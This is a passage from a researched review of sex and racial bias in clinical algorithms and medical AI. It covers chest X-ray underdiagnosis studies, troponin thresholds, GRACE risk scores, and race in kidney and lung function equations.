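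If women's breasts caused models to make more mistakes on their chest X-rays, the gap between women and men would appear across hospitals, and removing the breasts from the images should shrink it. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) tested both predictions. The researchers used the NIH and CheXpert collections and trained models on data in which 0%, 50% or 100% of patients were women. Some patients had more than a hundred X-rays, so the researchers kept only one per patient to stop a few people from dominating the results.

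Neither prediction held. In the NIH images, models detected pneumothorax better in men whatever the proportion of women in the training data, but in CheXpert they detected it better in women. Cropping out the lower two-fifths of each image, which removed the breasts, slightly worsened the results for both sexes and left the gap in place. Weng and colleagues also tested models trained on one collection with images from the other. They found a large gap for pneumothorax only when the test images came from the NIH, whichever collection the models were trained on.

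That last result suggests that the gap comes more from the NIH test images or their labels than from what the models learned. The cause could be wrong labels, how ill the patients were or image quality, but Weng and colleagues could not determine which. Until the cause is known, it is hard to tell whether the models would really miss more collapsed lungs in women or only appear to because of the NIH data.

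Clinical models can also perform worse for men than for women. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports a greater risk of error for men in detecting the disease from brain scans.

### Measurements that are less accurate for some patients

More data doesn't help much if the instrument collecting it is inaccurate. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates blood oxygen from how much red and infrared light passes through a finger. Skin pigment also absorbs some of the light, and the devices tend to overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin.

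A hypothetical warning system alerts nurses when a patient's oxygen reading falls below 92%. Two patients both have a true level of 89%, but the sensor reads 90% for the one with light skin and 93% for the one with dark skin, so the system raises an alert only for the first. This harms the second patient by delaying oxygen or other treatment.

Adding more patients with dark skin to the training data would not fully solve this. A reading of 93% corresponds to a different oxygen level in each of the two patients, and a model without data on their skin colour can't correct for the difference. The race in the hospital record is a poor substitute, since skin colour varies widely within every racial category. If the model's target is itself an oximeter reading, such as whether the reading will drop below 90% overnight, a test may find no gap between the groups, because the low oxygen levels that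 the oximeter misses would be missing from both the data used to train the model and the data used to check it. Detecting the error requires an independent measurement, such as a sample of arterial blood.

Women face a similar problem with models that detect liver disease from blood tests. Many published models were trained on the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, which holds blood results for 583 people. Of these, 416 have liver disease and only 142 are women. Researchers rebuilt four common types of model from this literature and ran each 100 times. Overall accuracy was between 71% and 79%, in line with the published figures, but all four models missed liver disease more often in women than in men. The smallest gap in false negative rates was 2.6 percentage points. The gap was 21 points for a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and 24 points for logistic regression, the two types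 that earlier papers had rated most effective on these data.

The models made the opposite error more often for men, wrongly labelling healthy men as ill, so overall accuracy was a poor guide to the harm. After the researchers balanced the sexes in the training data, all four models were more accurate for women than for men. But when the researchers also limited the models to the five most useful measurements, the models still missed more disease in women than in men, by 10 to 23 points.

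One possible reason is that the blood tests are less informative for women. Results varied less among women than among men, which gives a model less information for detecting disease. The tests also differed in how closely they tracked disease in each sex. For example, albumin, a protein made by the liver, was a stronger signal in men. Other research has found that liver injury can cause milder changes in women's blood, so a cutoff that suits men may miss disease in women.

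The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Each run held back 30% of the patients for testing, which included only about 43 women, and the 100 runs were not independent because they all used the same 583 people. But the gap was in the same direction for every type of model. In a clinic, this gap would mean late diagnosis for women and unnecessary follow-up for men.

### Learning from mistaken diagnoses

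A model trained on doctors' diagnoses can repeat the doctors' mistakes. Ganz and colleagues give depression as an example that disadvantages men. In one study, men answered a depression questionnaire differently when they expected a diagnosis to lead to burdensome treatment, but women did not. In another, the prevalence of depression in men changed when researchers counted aggressive behaviour as a symptom. A model trained on existing diagnoses would therefore learn to classify some depressed men as healthy.

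The way people code data can create similar errors. In the hearing-loss study that Arias-Duart and colleagues describe, the standard list of occupations had no category for homemakers. When the team added one, it applied to 35% of the women and none of the men. Occupation matters because noisy work can damage hearing, so the original list would have given a model poor information about those women.

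*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether image models miss illness more often in disadvantaged groups. The researchers trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, totalling 707,626 images. The networks received only the images, not the patients' sex, age or race. The researchers then measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often the networks gave the label "no finding" to a patient who had a disease. This is the false negative rate for disease of any kind. In a system that sorts patients by urgency, such an error could send an ill person to the back of the queue.

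| Collection | Images | Share female | Sex with more missed disease | Age group with most missed disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 371,858 | 47.8% | Female | Under 20 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 223,648 | 40.6% | Female | 20 to 40 |
| NIH (Bethesda) | 112,120 | 43.5% | Male | Over 80 |
| All three combined | 707,626 | 44.9% | Female | Under 20 |

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had data on race and insurance only for the Boston collection. In that collection, the network missed disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients, and in patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It often missed even more disease in patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, it missed more in Hispanic women than in white women. The exception in the NIH data may be partly due to chance, because the numbers were small. The NIH hospital is also unusual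 because it admits only patients whose illnesses its doctors are studying.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that the groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. If these groups' images were simply harder to read, one would expect more errors of both kinds. The researchers concluded that the networks were biased towards labelling these patients healthy, and might amplify a bias already present in doctors' diagnoses.

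### Could differences between the datasets explain the pattern?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* that the experiment could not support this conclusion, partly because disease is more common in some groups than in others. In CheXpert, 7% of white women over 40 and 9% of Asian and Black women over 40 had no finding on their X-ray. Among women under 40, the figures were 15% for white women, 14% for Asian women and 21% for Black women. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used one threshold for everyone. A network that detects signs of youth in an image will give "no finding" a higher score, because young patients more often have none. With a single threshold, it will then miss more of the young patients who are ill and raise fewer false alarms about those who are well.

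That is the same combination of errors that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. The mix of diseases may also matter. In the 2021 study, the patients whom the networks missed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. A group with more hard-to-see conditions would have more missed disease even if the network read every group's images equally well.

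If doctors had underdiagnosed some groups, their mistakes would be in the test labels as well as the training labels, because the researchers split each collection of images at random. Suppose that doctors missed the disease in 20 of 100 ill women. A network that repeated their mistakes would score 100 out of 100, while one that caught every case would score 80. The test could therefore make a biased network look fair or a fair one look biased. The labels were also unreliable because software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports. When researchers compared CheXpert's "no finding" labels with radiologists' own, the agreement score was as low as 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

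*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022) raised a related objection in the same journal. Seyyed-Kalantari's team knew about some of these problems. Their earlier paper *CheXclusion* (2020) called the automatic labels "silver" at best and noted that the three hospitals treat different kinds of patients. The 2021 paper also answers the point about prevalence. It argues that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if a disease is rarer in one group, because members of that group are at a disadvantage when a network misses their illness more often.

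This answer is convincing about the harm but not about the cause. If the labels are mostly right, an ill young woman whom the network labels healthy goes without care, whatever statistical process produced the error. But developers need to know the cause to choose the right fix. They can correct for differences in age or prevalence by reweighting the data or adjusting the threshold, but if the diagnoses used as labels are wrong, experts have to relabel the images. Bernhardt and colleagues claimed only that these data can't show whether the networks are fair.

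The 2021 study also shows that the choice of measure can reverse which group appears worse off. Among patients given a "no finding" result by the networks, women were less likely to be ill than men, and younger patients were less likely to be ill than older ones. The result was therefore more reliable for women, although ill women were more likely than ill men to receive it by mistake.

### What it means that image models can infer race

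The networks in these studies never received the patient's race, but they may have been able to infer it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from the pixels of medical images alone. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* reports that the models succeeded with several types of scan, including chest CT, and with images from other sources. Differences in age or tissue density did not explain their success, and the relevant information was spread across the whole image. The models could infer race even from images so degraded that experts no longer recognised them as medical scans.

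An image model can still detect a patient's race when race is left out of its inputs. Radiologists can't see race in these images, so they can't tell by looking whether a model has relied on it. If Black patients in the training data had more undiagnosed disease, a model could learn to rate Black patients as healthier than they are, and nobody reading the scans would notice.

But the finding does not show that race affects any model's diagnoses. A radiologist can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray without using it to decide whether there is a fracture, and a network may likewise contain information that has no effect on its diagnosis. To show that race has an effect, researchers have to test whether the diagnosis changes with it, and even then the change might make the diagnosis more accurate.

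The finding also does not show that race is a biological category. The models predicted a social label that correlates with many things, and nobody has identified which of them affect the image. Images also contain information unrelated to the body. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes models trained to identify which public collection a chest X-ray came from, and concludes that even large, carefully curated collections have recognisable differences. Earlier work had shown that models can identify the manufacturer of the X-ray machine.

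The traces that a hospital's machine leaves in its data can do harm even if a model makes no reference to race. Suppose that one hospital treats mostly Black patients with mild illness and another treats mostly white patients with severe illness. A model that recognises the first hospital's machine could learn to expect mild illness there. It would then underestimate the risk to severely ill patients of any race at that hospital, and most of those patients would be Black.

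### Do newer image models have the same gaps?

The networks in the 2020 and 2021 studies learned from a fixed list of disease labels, while newer vision-language models learn from images and text together. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested such a model on the Boston X-rays and found substantial gaps by sex, age and race in both missed disease and false alarms. As in the older study, groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms.

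The widest gaps were between age groups. Among ill women, the rate at which the model wrongly reported "no finding" differed by around 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. An audit that compared only women with men would have missed this difference.

The newer training method has thus not removed the problem, but part of the earlier dispute also applies to the audit. The Boston labels also come from software that reads radiologists' reports, and very old patients differ from young adults in how often they are ill and which illnesses they have. Runquist notes that research on racial bias in healthcare AI is deepest for Black patients and has gaps for other groups, so a lack of reported harm to Native American patients, for example, may only mean that few researchers have looked for it.

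## When does taking a patient's sex into account improve care?

Healthy women and men have different typical results on some medical tests and clear some drugs from the body at different speeds, so a single cutoff or dose can be wrong for one sex or both. This is the argument for what Cirillo and colleagues call desirable bias. However, treating the sexes differently improves care only if doctors act on the difference and their action helps the patient. Most of the evidence on the best-known examples does not show whether this happens.

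### A lower dose of zolpidem for women

Zolpidem is a sleeping pill that women clear more slowly than men. *Fast-Acting Sublingual Zolpidem for Middle-of-the-Night Wakefulness* reports that its concentration in the blood is up to 40% higher in women. In January 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called for halving the recommended dose for women, from 10 mg to 5 mg for ordinary tablets and from 12.5 mg to 6.25 mg for slow-release ones. A news report cited in *Social Media Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Drug Safety Communication* attributed this to laboratory studies showing that the drug could leave patients drowsy the next morning and at risk of a car accident. Men can start on either dose, according to *Effect of CYP3A4 metabolism on sex differences in the pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics*.

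Halving the dose more than corrects for a 40% difference. If the concentration in the blood is proportional to the dose, a woman who takes 5 mg has about 70% of the concentration of a man who takes 10 mg, and she would need about 7 mg to match him. The lower dose may therefore be too weak for some women, although for someone who drives to work in the morning, too high a dose of a sleeping pill is more dangerous than too low a dose.

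Critics also argued that the FDA lacked firm clinical evidence. *Gender differences in spontaneous adverse event reports associated with zolpidem*, a South Korean study, cites a reanalysis of earlier data that confirmed that women clear the drug more slowly, which body weight did not explain. But the reanalysis found no difference between women and men in how well the drug worked or in its side effects. The case for the lower dose therefore rests more on drug levels than on patient outcomes. The sexes may still fare differently on the same dose, since a study can easily miss a rare harm such as a car crash. South Korea did not lower its starting dose for women.

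Cirillo and colleagues use zolpidem to show why researchers should study the sexes separately, though they mistakenly say the new dosing is based on weight. In *Advancing evidence-based regulation* (2026), two organisations that promote research on sex differences and women's health asked the FDA to review more drug labels, citing zolpidem as a precedent.

An AI system that follows the US label may recommend different starting doses for a woman and a man who are otherwise identical. A paired test would count this as a changed answer, so researchers need to score such cases separately before they treat a high rate of changed answers as a fault.

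### Lower troponin thresholds for women

Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. Doctors suspect a heart attack when a patient's troponin level is higher than that of 99% of healthy people. On sensitive modern tests, this threshold is about twice as high for men as for women, so a single threshold set between the two can miss heart damage in women.

Favaro (2026), in *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms*, describes Karen Humphrey, who was 47 when she went to hospital in British Columbia with a squeezing feeling in her chest and pain down her arm. Doctors told her her troponin was too low for a heart attack. She insisted on more tests, and an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, showed that one was 90% blocked. Favaro doesn't report her troponin level, so we can't tell whether a threshold for women would have caught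 the problem.

An earlier cohort study, *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, gave reason to expect that a lower threshold would save lives. Of the women whose heart attacks were detected only by a sensitive test with sex-specific thresholds, 25% died or had another heart attack within a year, compared with 4% of women without a heart attack.

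The first randomised trial to put such thresholds into practice took place in ten Scottish hospitals. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) analysed its results for 22,562 women and 25,720 men with a suspected heart attack or a related condition. At first, doctors saw only the results of an older test, with a threshold of 40 or 50 ng/l (nanograms per litre) for both sexes. Each hospital then switched, at a randomly assigned time, to a more sensitive test with thresholds of 16 ng/l for women and 34 ng/l for men. The laboratories ran both tests throughout, so the researchers knew which patients the older one had missed.

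The new test and thresholds raised the number of women with detected heart damage by 42%, from 3,521 to 4,991, but the number of men by only 6%, from 5,068 to 5,369. Of the newly identified women, 13% had a heart attack or died of heart disease within a year, compared with 2% of women below the threshold.

The 42% overstates the effect of the sex-specific threshold, because the hospitals changed the test at the same time. A shared threshold on the new test would have been 26 ng/l. At least 569 of the 1,470 newly identified women had levels above that, so the new test would have identified them without a sex-specific threshold.

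### Did the women get better care?

More women received treatment after the switch, but so did more men. The table shows the share of patients with heart damage who had each procedure.

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angiogram | 18% | 26% | 38% | 46% |
| Stent or bypass surgery | 10% | 15% | 26% | 34% |

The share of patients who had an angiogram rose by eight percentage points in both sexes, although the switch to the new test had identified few additional men. Much of the increase among women may therefore have come from a general change in practice or from doctors' use of the new test, rather than from the lower threshold. The newly identified women were less likely to receive recommended treatments than the women the older test had already identified.

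Part of the treatment gap between women and men may be justified. Among the newly identified women for whom a panel of doctors agreed on a diagnosis, only 32% had a classic heart attack, the kind caused by a clot in a diseased artery. About half had heart damage that did not come from a lack of blood flow, and the usual treatments may not suit them. But Lee and colleagues also found a gap among patients with classic heart attacks. After the switch, 35% of these women and 57% of the men had a stent or bypass surgery. The panel may also have missed some of the women's heart attacks, because fewer women had the angiograms that would have revealed them.

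The women's outcomes did not improve. Of those with heart damage, 18% had another heart attack or died of heart disease within a year before the switch, and 17% did so after it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the hazard ratio, which compares the rate of these events after the switch with the rate before it, was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.33). The data are therefore compatible with anything from an 8% reduction to a 33% increase, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. For men the ratio was 0.85 (0.71 to 1.01), and the difference between the sexes was not statistically significant.

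Possible explanations are that women were undertreated or that the treatments worked less well in them. Men who had a stent or bypass surgery had about half the odds of a later heart attack or death from heart disease compared with untreated men (an odds ratio of 0.51), but the ratio for women was 0.90 and not clearly different from 1. However, doctors had chosen whom to treat, so the treated and untreated patients may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. In TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury*, Hayes, an outside commentator, argued that hospitals that identify more women at risk also need a plan for lowering that risk, because otherwise they may only have bought a more accurate and more expensive test.

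In Swedish registry data on 12,489 patients, sex-specific troponin thresholds raised the number of heart attack diagnoses by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men, according to *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*. The hazard ratio for later heart problems was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03.

Cardiologists have nevertheless moved further towards separate thresholds. In August 2026 four international heart societies published a new definition of a heart attack. HCPLive (2026) reports that it requires sex-specific troponin limits because the task force concluded that uniform limits systematically miss heart damage in women. ACC's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026) describes this more mildly as support for such limits. The change is reasonable for diagnosis, since the women it identifies are at higher risk, but the Scottish trial gives little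 reason to expect fewer deaths unless treatment changes too.

Two other trials isolate the effect of the threshold better. *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin—Optimizing the Diagnosis of Acute Myocardial Infarction/Injury in Women* describes a Canadian trial in 30 hospitals that replaces a shared threshold with a lower one for women on the same kind of sensitive test, and measures diagnosis, treatment and outcomes. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn* lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting. *DANSPOT* describes a similar trial, in 22 of Denmark's 23 clinical centres, that also adapts the thresholds to the Danish population.

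Developers usually test an AI model on how well it detects or predicts illness. A system that applied the Scottish thresholds would look successful on that measure because it would find more women at risk, even though the trial found no clear benefit for them.

### Risk scores with separate models for women and men

The GRACE score estimates the risk of death in patients with an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden drop in blood flow to the heart. Guidelines recommend it for the most common form, in which the heart's electrical trace lacks the typical sign of a completely blocked artery. Patients whose risk of dying in hospital exceeds 3% count as high-risk and should have an early angiogram, with treatment of any blockage. Version 2.0 of the score uses eight variables, including age, heart rate and troponin, but not sex.

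*Sex-specific evaluation and redevelopment of the GRACE score* (Wenzl, Kraler and colleagues, 2022) tested version 2.0 of the score on 420,781 patients in the UK and Switzerland. The score underestimated women's risk of death more than men's. It also ranked women by risk less accurately, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.86 for men. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is one of the score's eight inputs and can mislead when sex is ignored. Women had lower creatinine levels, which made their kidneys look healthier than men's, but a measure of kidney function that adjusts for sex showed the opposite.

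For version 3.0, the researchers trained one machine learning model on women and another on men, using the same eight facts and the old score's estimate. The table shows how many patients changed risk group as a result.

| | Moved up to high risk | Moved down from high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Women, UK | 7.9% | 2.7% |
| Men, UK | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Women, Switzerland | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| Men, Switzerland | 2.2% | 7.2% |

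In the UK data, the share of women in the high-risk group grew by about five percentage points. In Switzerland it grew by less than one point, and the main change was fewer men in the group. Moving men to the lower-risk group did not raise the death rate there.

The new score was more accurate for both sexes. Separate models for women and men corrected the underestimate of women's risk, but deaths remained harder to predict in women. In the Swiss data, which the researchers had not used for training, the AUC was 0.87 for women and 0.91 for men.

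It is harder to tell whether the change would improve care. Among Swiss patients with data on early treatment, 75.0% of the women rated high-risk by version 2.0 received that treatment within a day, compared with 81.4% of the women rated lower. Men showed the same pattern. Doctors may have had good reasons for this, such as a patient's frailty, but a high-risk rating didn't guarantee faster treatment.

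Early treatment may also not be what a high-risk patient needs, because a patient can be at high risk of death for reasons that a stent won't fix. As part of a study of 609,063 patients, Wenzl, Kofoed and colleagues (2025), in *Extension of the GRACE score for non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome*, confirmed the new score's accuracy in data from Switzerland and six countries that the 2022 study had not covered. But they noted that the existing risk groups did not predict who gained from early treatment in combined analyses that included randomised trials.

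They therefore built another model to predict the benefit of early treatment itself. They used data from a Danish trial that had randomly assigned patients to an angiogram within 12 hours or after 48 to 72 hours. They trained the model on patients from some of the hospitals and tested it on 1,036 patients from the others. Early treatment reduced the rate of death and serious heart problems by 40% among patients with a high predicted benefit, but had no measurable benefit for the other patients.

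This finding is closer to what a doctor needs to know, but it comes from a reanalysis of a finished trial. Doctors did not use the new models to choose treatment in either GRACE study, so it is unknown whether doing so would have helped the reclassified women.

### When adding sex makes predictions worse

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) showed that using extra information about patients can make a model's predictions less accurate for the people who provide it. The overall error rate can fall at the same time, so developers who check only the average may not notice the harm.

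One test for the fair use of a group attribute has two conditions. Every group should get predictions at least as accurate as those from a model trained without the attribute. Every group should also get predictions at least as accurate under its own label as under another group's, since otherwise patients would benefit from misreporting their group. To run the test, developers need to train only one additional model, the one without the attribute, and compare the errors group by group.

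Suppose a clinic must decide which patients with a certain symptom to refer for a scan. It sees 100 younger men, 100 older men, 100 younger women and 100 older women. The illness is common in younger men and older women, and rarer in the other two groups. A model that doesn't use sex or age can only refer everyone or no one, and it makes fewer errors if it refers everyone.

The developers then add sex and age. Their model gives one point to men and one point to patients under 65, and refers patients with two points, so it refers only men under 65. This is the best a simple points system can do here.

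| Group of 100 | Number ill | Errors without sex and age | Errors with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Older men | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Younger women | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Older women | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| Total | 205 | 195 | 125 |

Total errors fall from 195 to 125, but errors for older women rise from 25 to 75. The first model sends 25 healthy older women for an unnecessary scan, whereas the second misses all 75 who are ill. The second model fails both conditions of the test, because older women would do better with the first model and would also do better if the clinic recorded them as younger men.

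An audit by sex alone would miss this, because errors for women as a whole fall from 105 to 95. This happens because the points system adds the effects of sex and age separately, although age has opposite effects in women and men. If the developers gave each combination of sex and age its own score, the model would also refer older women, and the total would fall to 75 errors. With real patients, however, smaller groups provide less data, so a model with many separate scores can fit chance patterns that don't hold for other patients.

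Suriyakumar and colleagues checked models for several clinical prediction tasks and found that adding personal attributes often failed to improve predictions for every group that reported them. They traced such failures to standard practices in model development. Their test measures only accuracy, so a model can pass it and still bring patients no clear benefit, as with the Scottish thresholds. The test also relies on the recorded group, although recorded sex is misleading for some patients.

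GRACE 3.0 ranked women's risk more accurately than version 2.0 did, but this doesn't show that accounting for sex caused the improvement. The two versions also differ in their training data and statistical method, which may explain some or all of it. A better comparison would be between version 3.0 and a model trained in the same way on the same patients, but with women and men together. The registries hold enough patients to repeat this comparison for women and men of different ages.

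## Should clinical algorithms use a patient's race?

For decades, doctors have entered patients' race into equations that estimate kidney function, lung function and the risk of heart disease. Most of these equations are simple enough for a pocket calculator, but AI systems and hospital software use their results. For example, *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* describes heart-risk calculators built into health-record systems, and electronic reminders that prompt doctors to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. Some language models have also repeated the debunked racial claims behind the older equations.

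The formulas are public, and researchers can run them with and without race on the same patients, so they provide better evidence on the effects of adding or removing race than most AI models do. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more hospitals and medical specialties are abandoning tools that use race.

Including race made Black patients look healthier in the kidney and lung equations, but usually made them look more likely to fall ill in heart-risk equations. Removing it therefore tends to qualify more Black patients for kidney and lung care but fewer for heart drugs.

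### Kidney function

Creatinine comes from muscle, and healthy kidneys filter it out of the blood. Laboratories use the creatinine level and the patient's age and sex to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. A low eGFR means the kidneys work poorly.

The older equations also had a race factor. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) reports that it raised Black patients' results by about 16%. The rationale was that Black Americans supposedly had more muscle, and so more creatinine in the blood for the same kidney function.

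The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, a research group, published a widely used version in 2009 and replaced it with a race-free one in 2021. For a man whose creatinine level *C* is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the two equations are:

*2009: eGFR = 141 × (C/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black*

*2021: eGFR = 142 × (C/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age*

The table gives the results for a 50-year-old man at two levels of creatinine. An eGFR that stays below 60 indicates chronic kidney disease. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20.

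| Creatinine | 2009 equation, Black | 2009 equation, not Black | 2021 equation, everyone | Relevant threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mg/dl | 62.0 | 53.5 | 56.4 | 60 (kidney disease) |
| 3.6 mg/dl | 21.5 | 18.6 | 19.7 | 20 (transplant list) |

At both levels, the old equation placed a Black man on the healthier side of the threshold and any other man with the same blood test result on the sicker side. The Black man's creatinine would have had to rise from 3.6 to about 3.8 for him to reach the transplant threshold. The new equation places both men on the sicker side.

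The new equation's results lie between the old equation's results for Black patients and those for everyone else, so patients who are not Black now look slightly healthier than before. For example, a 50-year-old man who is not Black and has a creatinine level of 3.5 had an eGFR of 19.2 under the old equation and has 20.4 under the new one, so he must now wait longer to join the list.

The new equation also loses some accuracy. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which leaving out race led to lower estimates of kidney function, relative to the true value, for Black patients than for white patients. Some Black patients may therefore look sicker than they are, and their doctors may withhold drugs that the kidneys clear. A blood test for another substance, cystatin C, reduces this problem because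 its level depends less on muscle.

### What the change did for transplant candidates

For years, the race factor in the equation used to estimate kidney function delayed Black patients' access to kidney transplants, according to The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025). In June 2022 the US transplant network required race-free estimates for all new registrations. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that this rule did not help Black patients already on the list, whose listing the old equation might have delayed. Transplant centres also had to review their lists and credit patients who had been delayed with the waiting time they had lost.

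*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports results for 274 eligible Black patients at one centre. By April 2024, 109 of them had been credited with extra waiting time, ranging from one month to 21 years, with an average of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. Another 104 received no credit because the centre lacked the laboratory records to show when their kidney function had fallen far enough to qualify. Of the rest, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died.

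The change clearly benefited those 109 patients, because waiting time counts towards priority for a kidney. But it did not increase the supply of kidneys, so it also moved other patients back. That is fair if the old equation had wrongly put the others ahead. The study did not report how many of the 109 received a transplant because of the extra waiting time.

### Lung function

To test lung function, a patient blows as hard as possible into a device called a spirometer. It measures the total volume of air the patient breathes out and the volume in the first second. Software compares both volumes with those of healthy people of the same age, sex and height, and usually labels a result abnormal if it falls in the lowest 5% for that group.

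Horsfall and colleagues trace the practice of adjusting lung capacity measurements for race to Samuel Cartwright, a doctor on American slave plantations. Cartwright measured about 20% less lung capacity in enslaved Black people than in free white people and took this as evidence that Black people were fit for slavery. In 1974, a study of asbestos workers reported a 13% difference between Black and white workers without properly accounting for their social and environmental conditions. Manufacturers built versions of that figure into spirometers around the world.

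In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative published separate equations for predicting normal lung function in several racial groups. In 2023 the leading American and European respiratory societies endorsed a race-neutral replacement, which averages across the groups. Suppose the old equations set the lower limit of normal at 2.4 litres for a Black man and 2.8 litres for a white man of the same age and height, and the new one sets it at 2.6 litres for both. The result for a Black man who breathes out 2.5 litres would change from normal to abnormal, and the result for a white man who breathes out 2.7 litres would change from abnormal to normal.

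Switching from race-specific to race-neutral equations often changes whether a patient's lung function is classed as normal. Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, applied both sets of equations to patients at a Boston hospital. With the race-neutral equations, 19.2% of 988 Black patients went from normal to abnormal on at least one of two lung function measurements, and 15.0% of 22,297 white patients went from abnormal to normal on at least one.

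### Does the new lung equation find disease or create it?

The answer depends on why average lung volumes differ by race. If Black people in the reference data had smaller lungs because of polluted air, poor nutrition or poor housing, the old equations treated the damage as normal and missed disease. If the difference comes from harmless variation in body shape, the new equation classifies some healthy Black people as ill. Both explanations could be partly true.

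To find an answer, Vyas and colleagues looked at what happened to the patients later. Among Black patients, the volume they could breathe out in one second fell by 2.06% a year in those whom the new equation reclassified as abnormal, 1.59% in those who were normal under both equations and 1.89% in those who were abnormal under both. The reclassified patients' rate of decline was thus closer to that of patients who were abnormal under both equations than to that of patients who were normal under both. Among white patients, the volume fell by 1.82% a year in those reclassified as normal, close to the 1.97% in those who were normal under both equations and less than the 2.45% in those who were abnormal under both.

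This pattern favours the new equation, but the differences were not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the reclassified Black patients ran from 0.64% to 3.47%, which includes the averages of both comparison groups. Total lung volume did not show the same pattern, as it declined about as fast in the reclassified Black patients as in those who were normal throughout, possibly because some of the sickest patients had died or dropped out before a later test.

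Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues (2025), in *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, reached the opposite conclusion with data on 9,147 patients in California. Equations that included race better fitted the lung volumes of people with normal results. When the researchers used the race-neutral equation to diagnose blocked airways, they counted 45% of positive results in Black patients as false and found that the equation missed 27% of Black patients with the condition.

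But Zavorsky and colleagues used the race-specific equations as the benchmark for who was ill, so their error rates measure how often the two kinds of equation disagree, not which kind is right. The better fit doesn't show which is right either, because an equation can accurately describe typical lung function in a group even if many of its members have breathed bad air all their lives. Race also explained no more than 4% of the variation, and one of the two statistical tests of predictive accuracy found no significant benefit from including it.

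Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, responds to an editorial that had welcomed the race-neutral equation as a way to make care fairer. Wallbanks accepts that the equation rightly makes disease easier to detect in Black patients, but objects that early disease may now look normal in white patients. Pooling diverse populations widens the range of normal results, which already spanned as much as two litres in some age groups, and a white patient's result, as a percentage of the predicted value, can rise by up to 15%. Wallbanks also points out that the new equation reuses the old data without adding any populations that the earlier one left out.

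The objection about missed disease is plausible, particularly for lung scarring, where patients can have serious symptoms while their results are still at the low end of normal. But Wallbanks gives no data on how often this happens, and the Boston results for white patients are somewhat reassuring. Wallbanks would prefer to compare each patient's results with their own best results from their twenties. That would avoid the question of race, but few patients have results from that age.

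Even a correct reclassification can help a patient in one setting and harm the same patient in another. In the studies that Horsfall and colleagues review, researchers estimated that the race-neutral equation would:

- shorten the wait for a lung transplant by 4.3 days for Black and Asian candidates and lengthen it by 1.1 days for white and Hispanic ones
- double Black adults' eligibility for compensation for lung damage and reduce white adults' eligibility by a quarter
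- disqualify more Black adults, and fewer white adults, from jobs such as firefighting
- reduce surgeons' referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%, because patients with weak lungs may not survive the operation.

The last estimate comes from surgeons' answers about hypothetical patients. Fewer operations could protect patients if the old estimate of lung function was too high, but patients would lose a chance of a cure if the new one is too low. Surgeons may also need a different cutoff, because they learned to use the old one with race-adjusted results.

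### Race-free heart-risk equations

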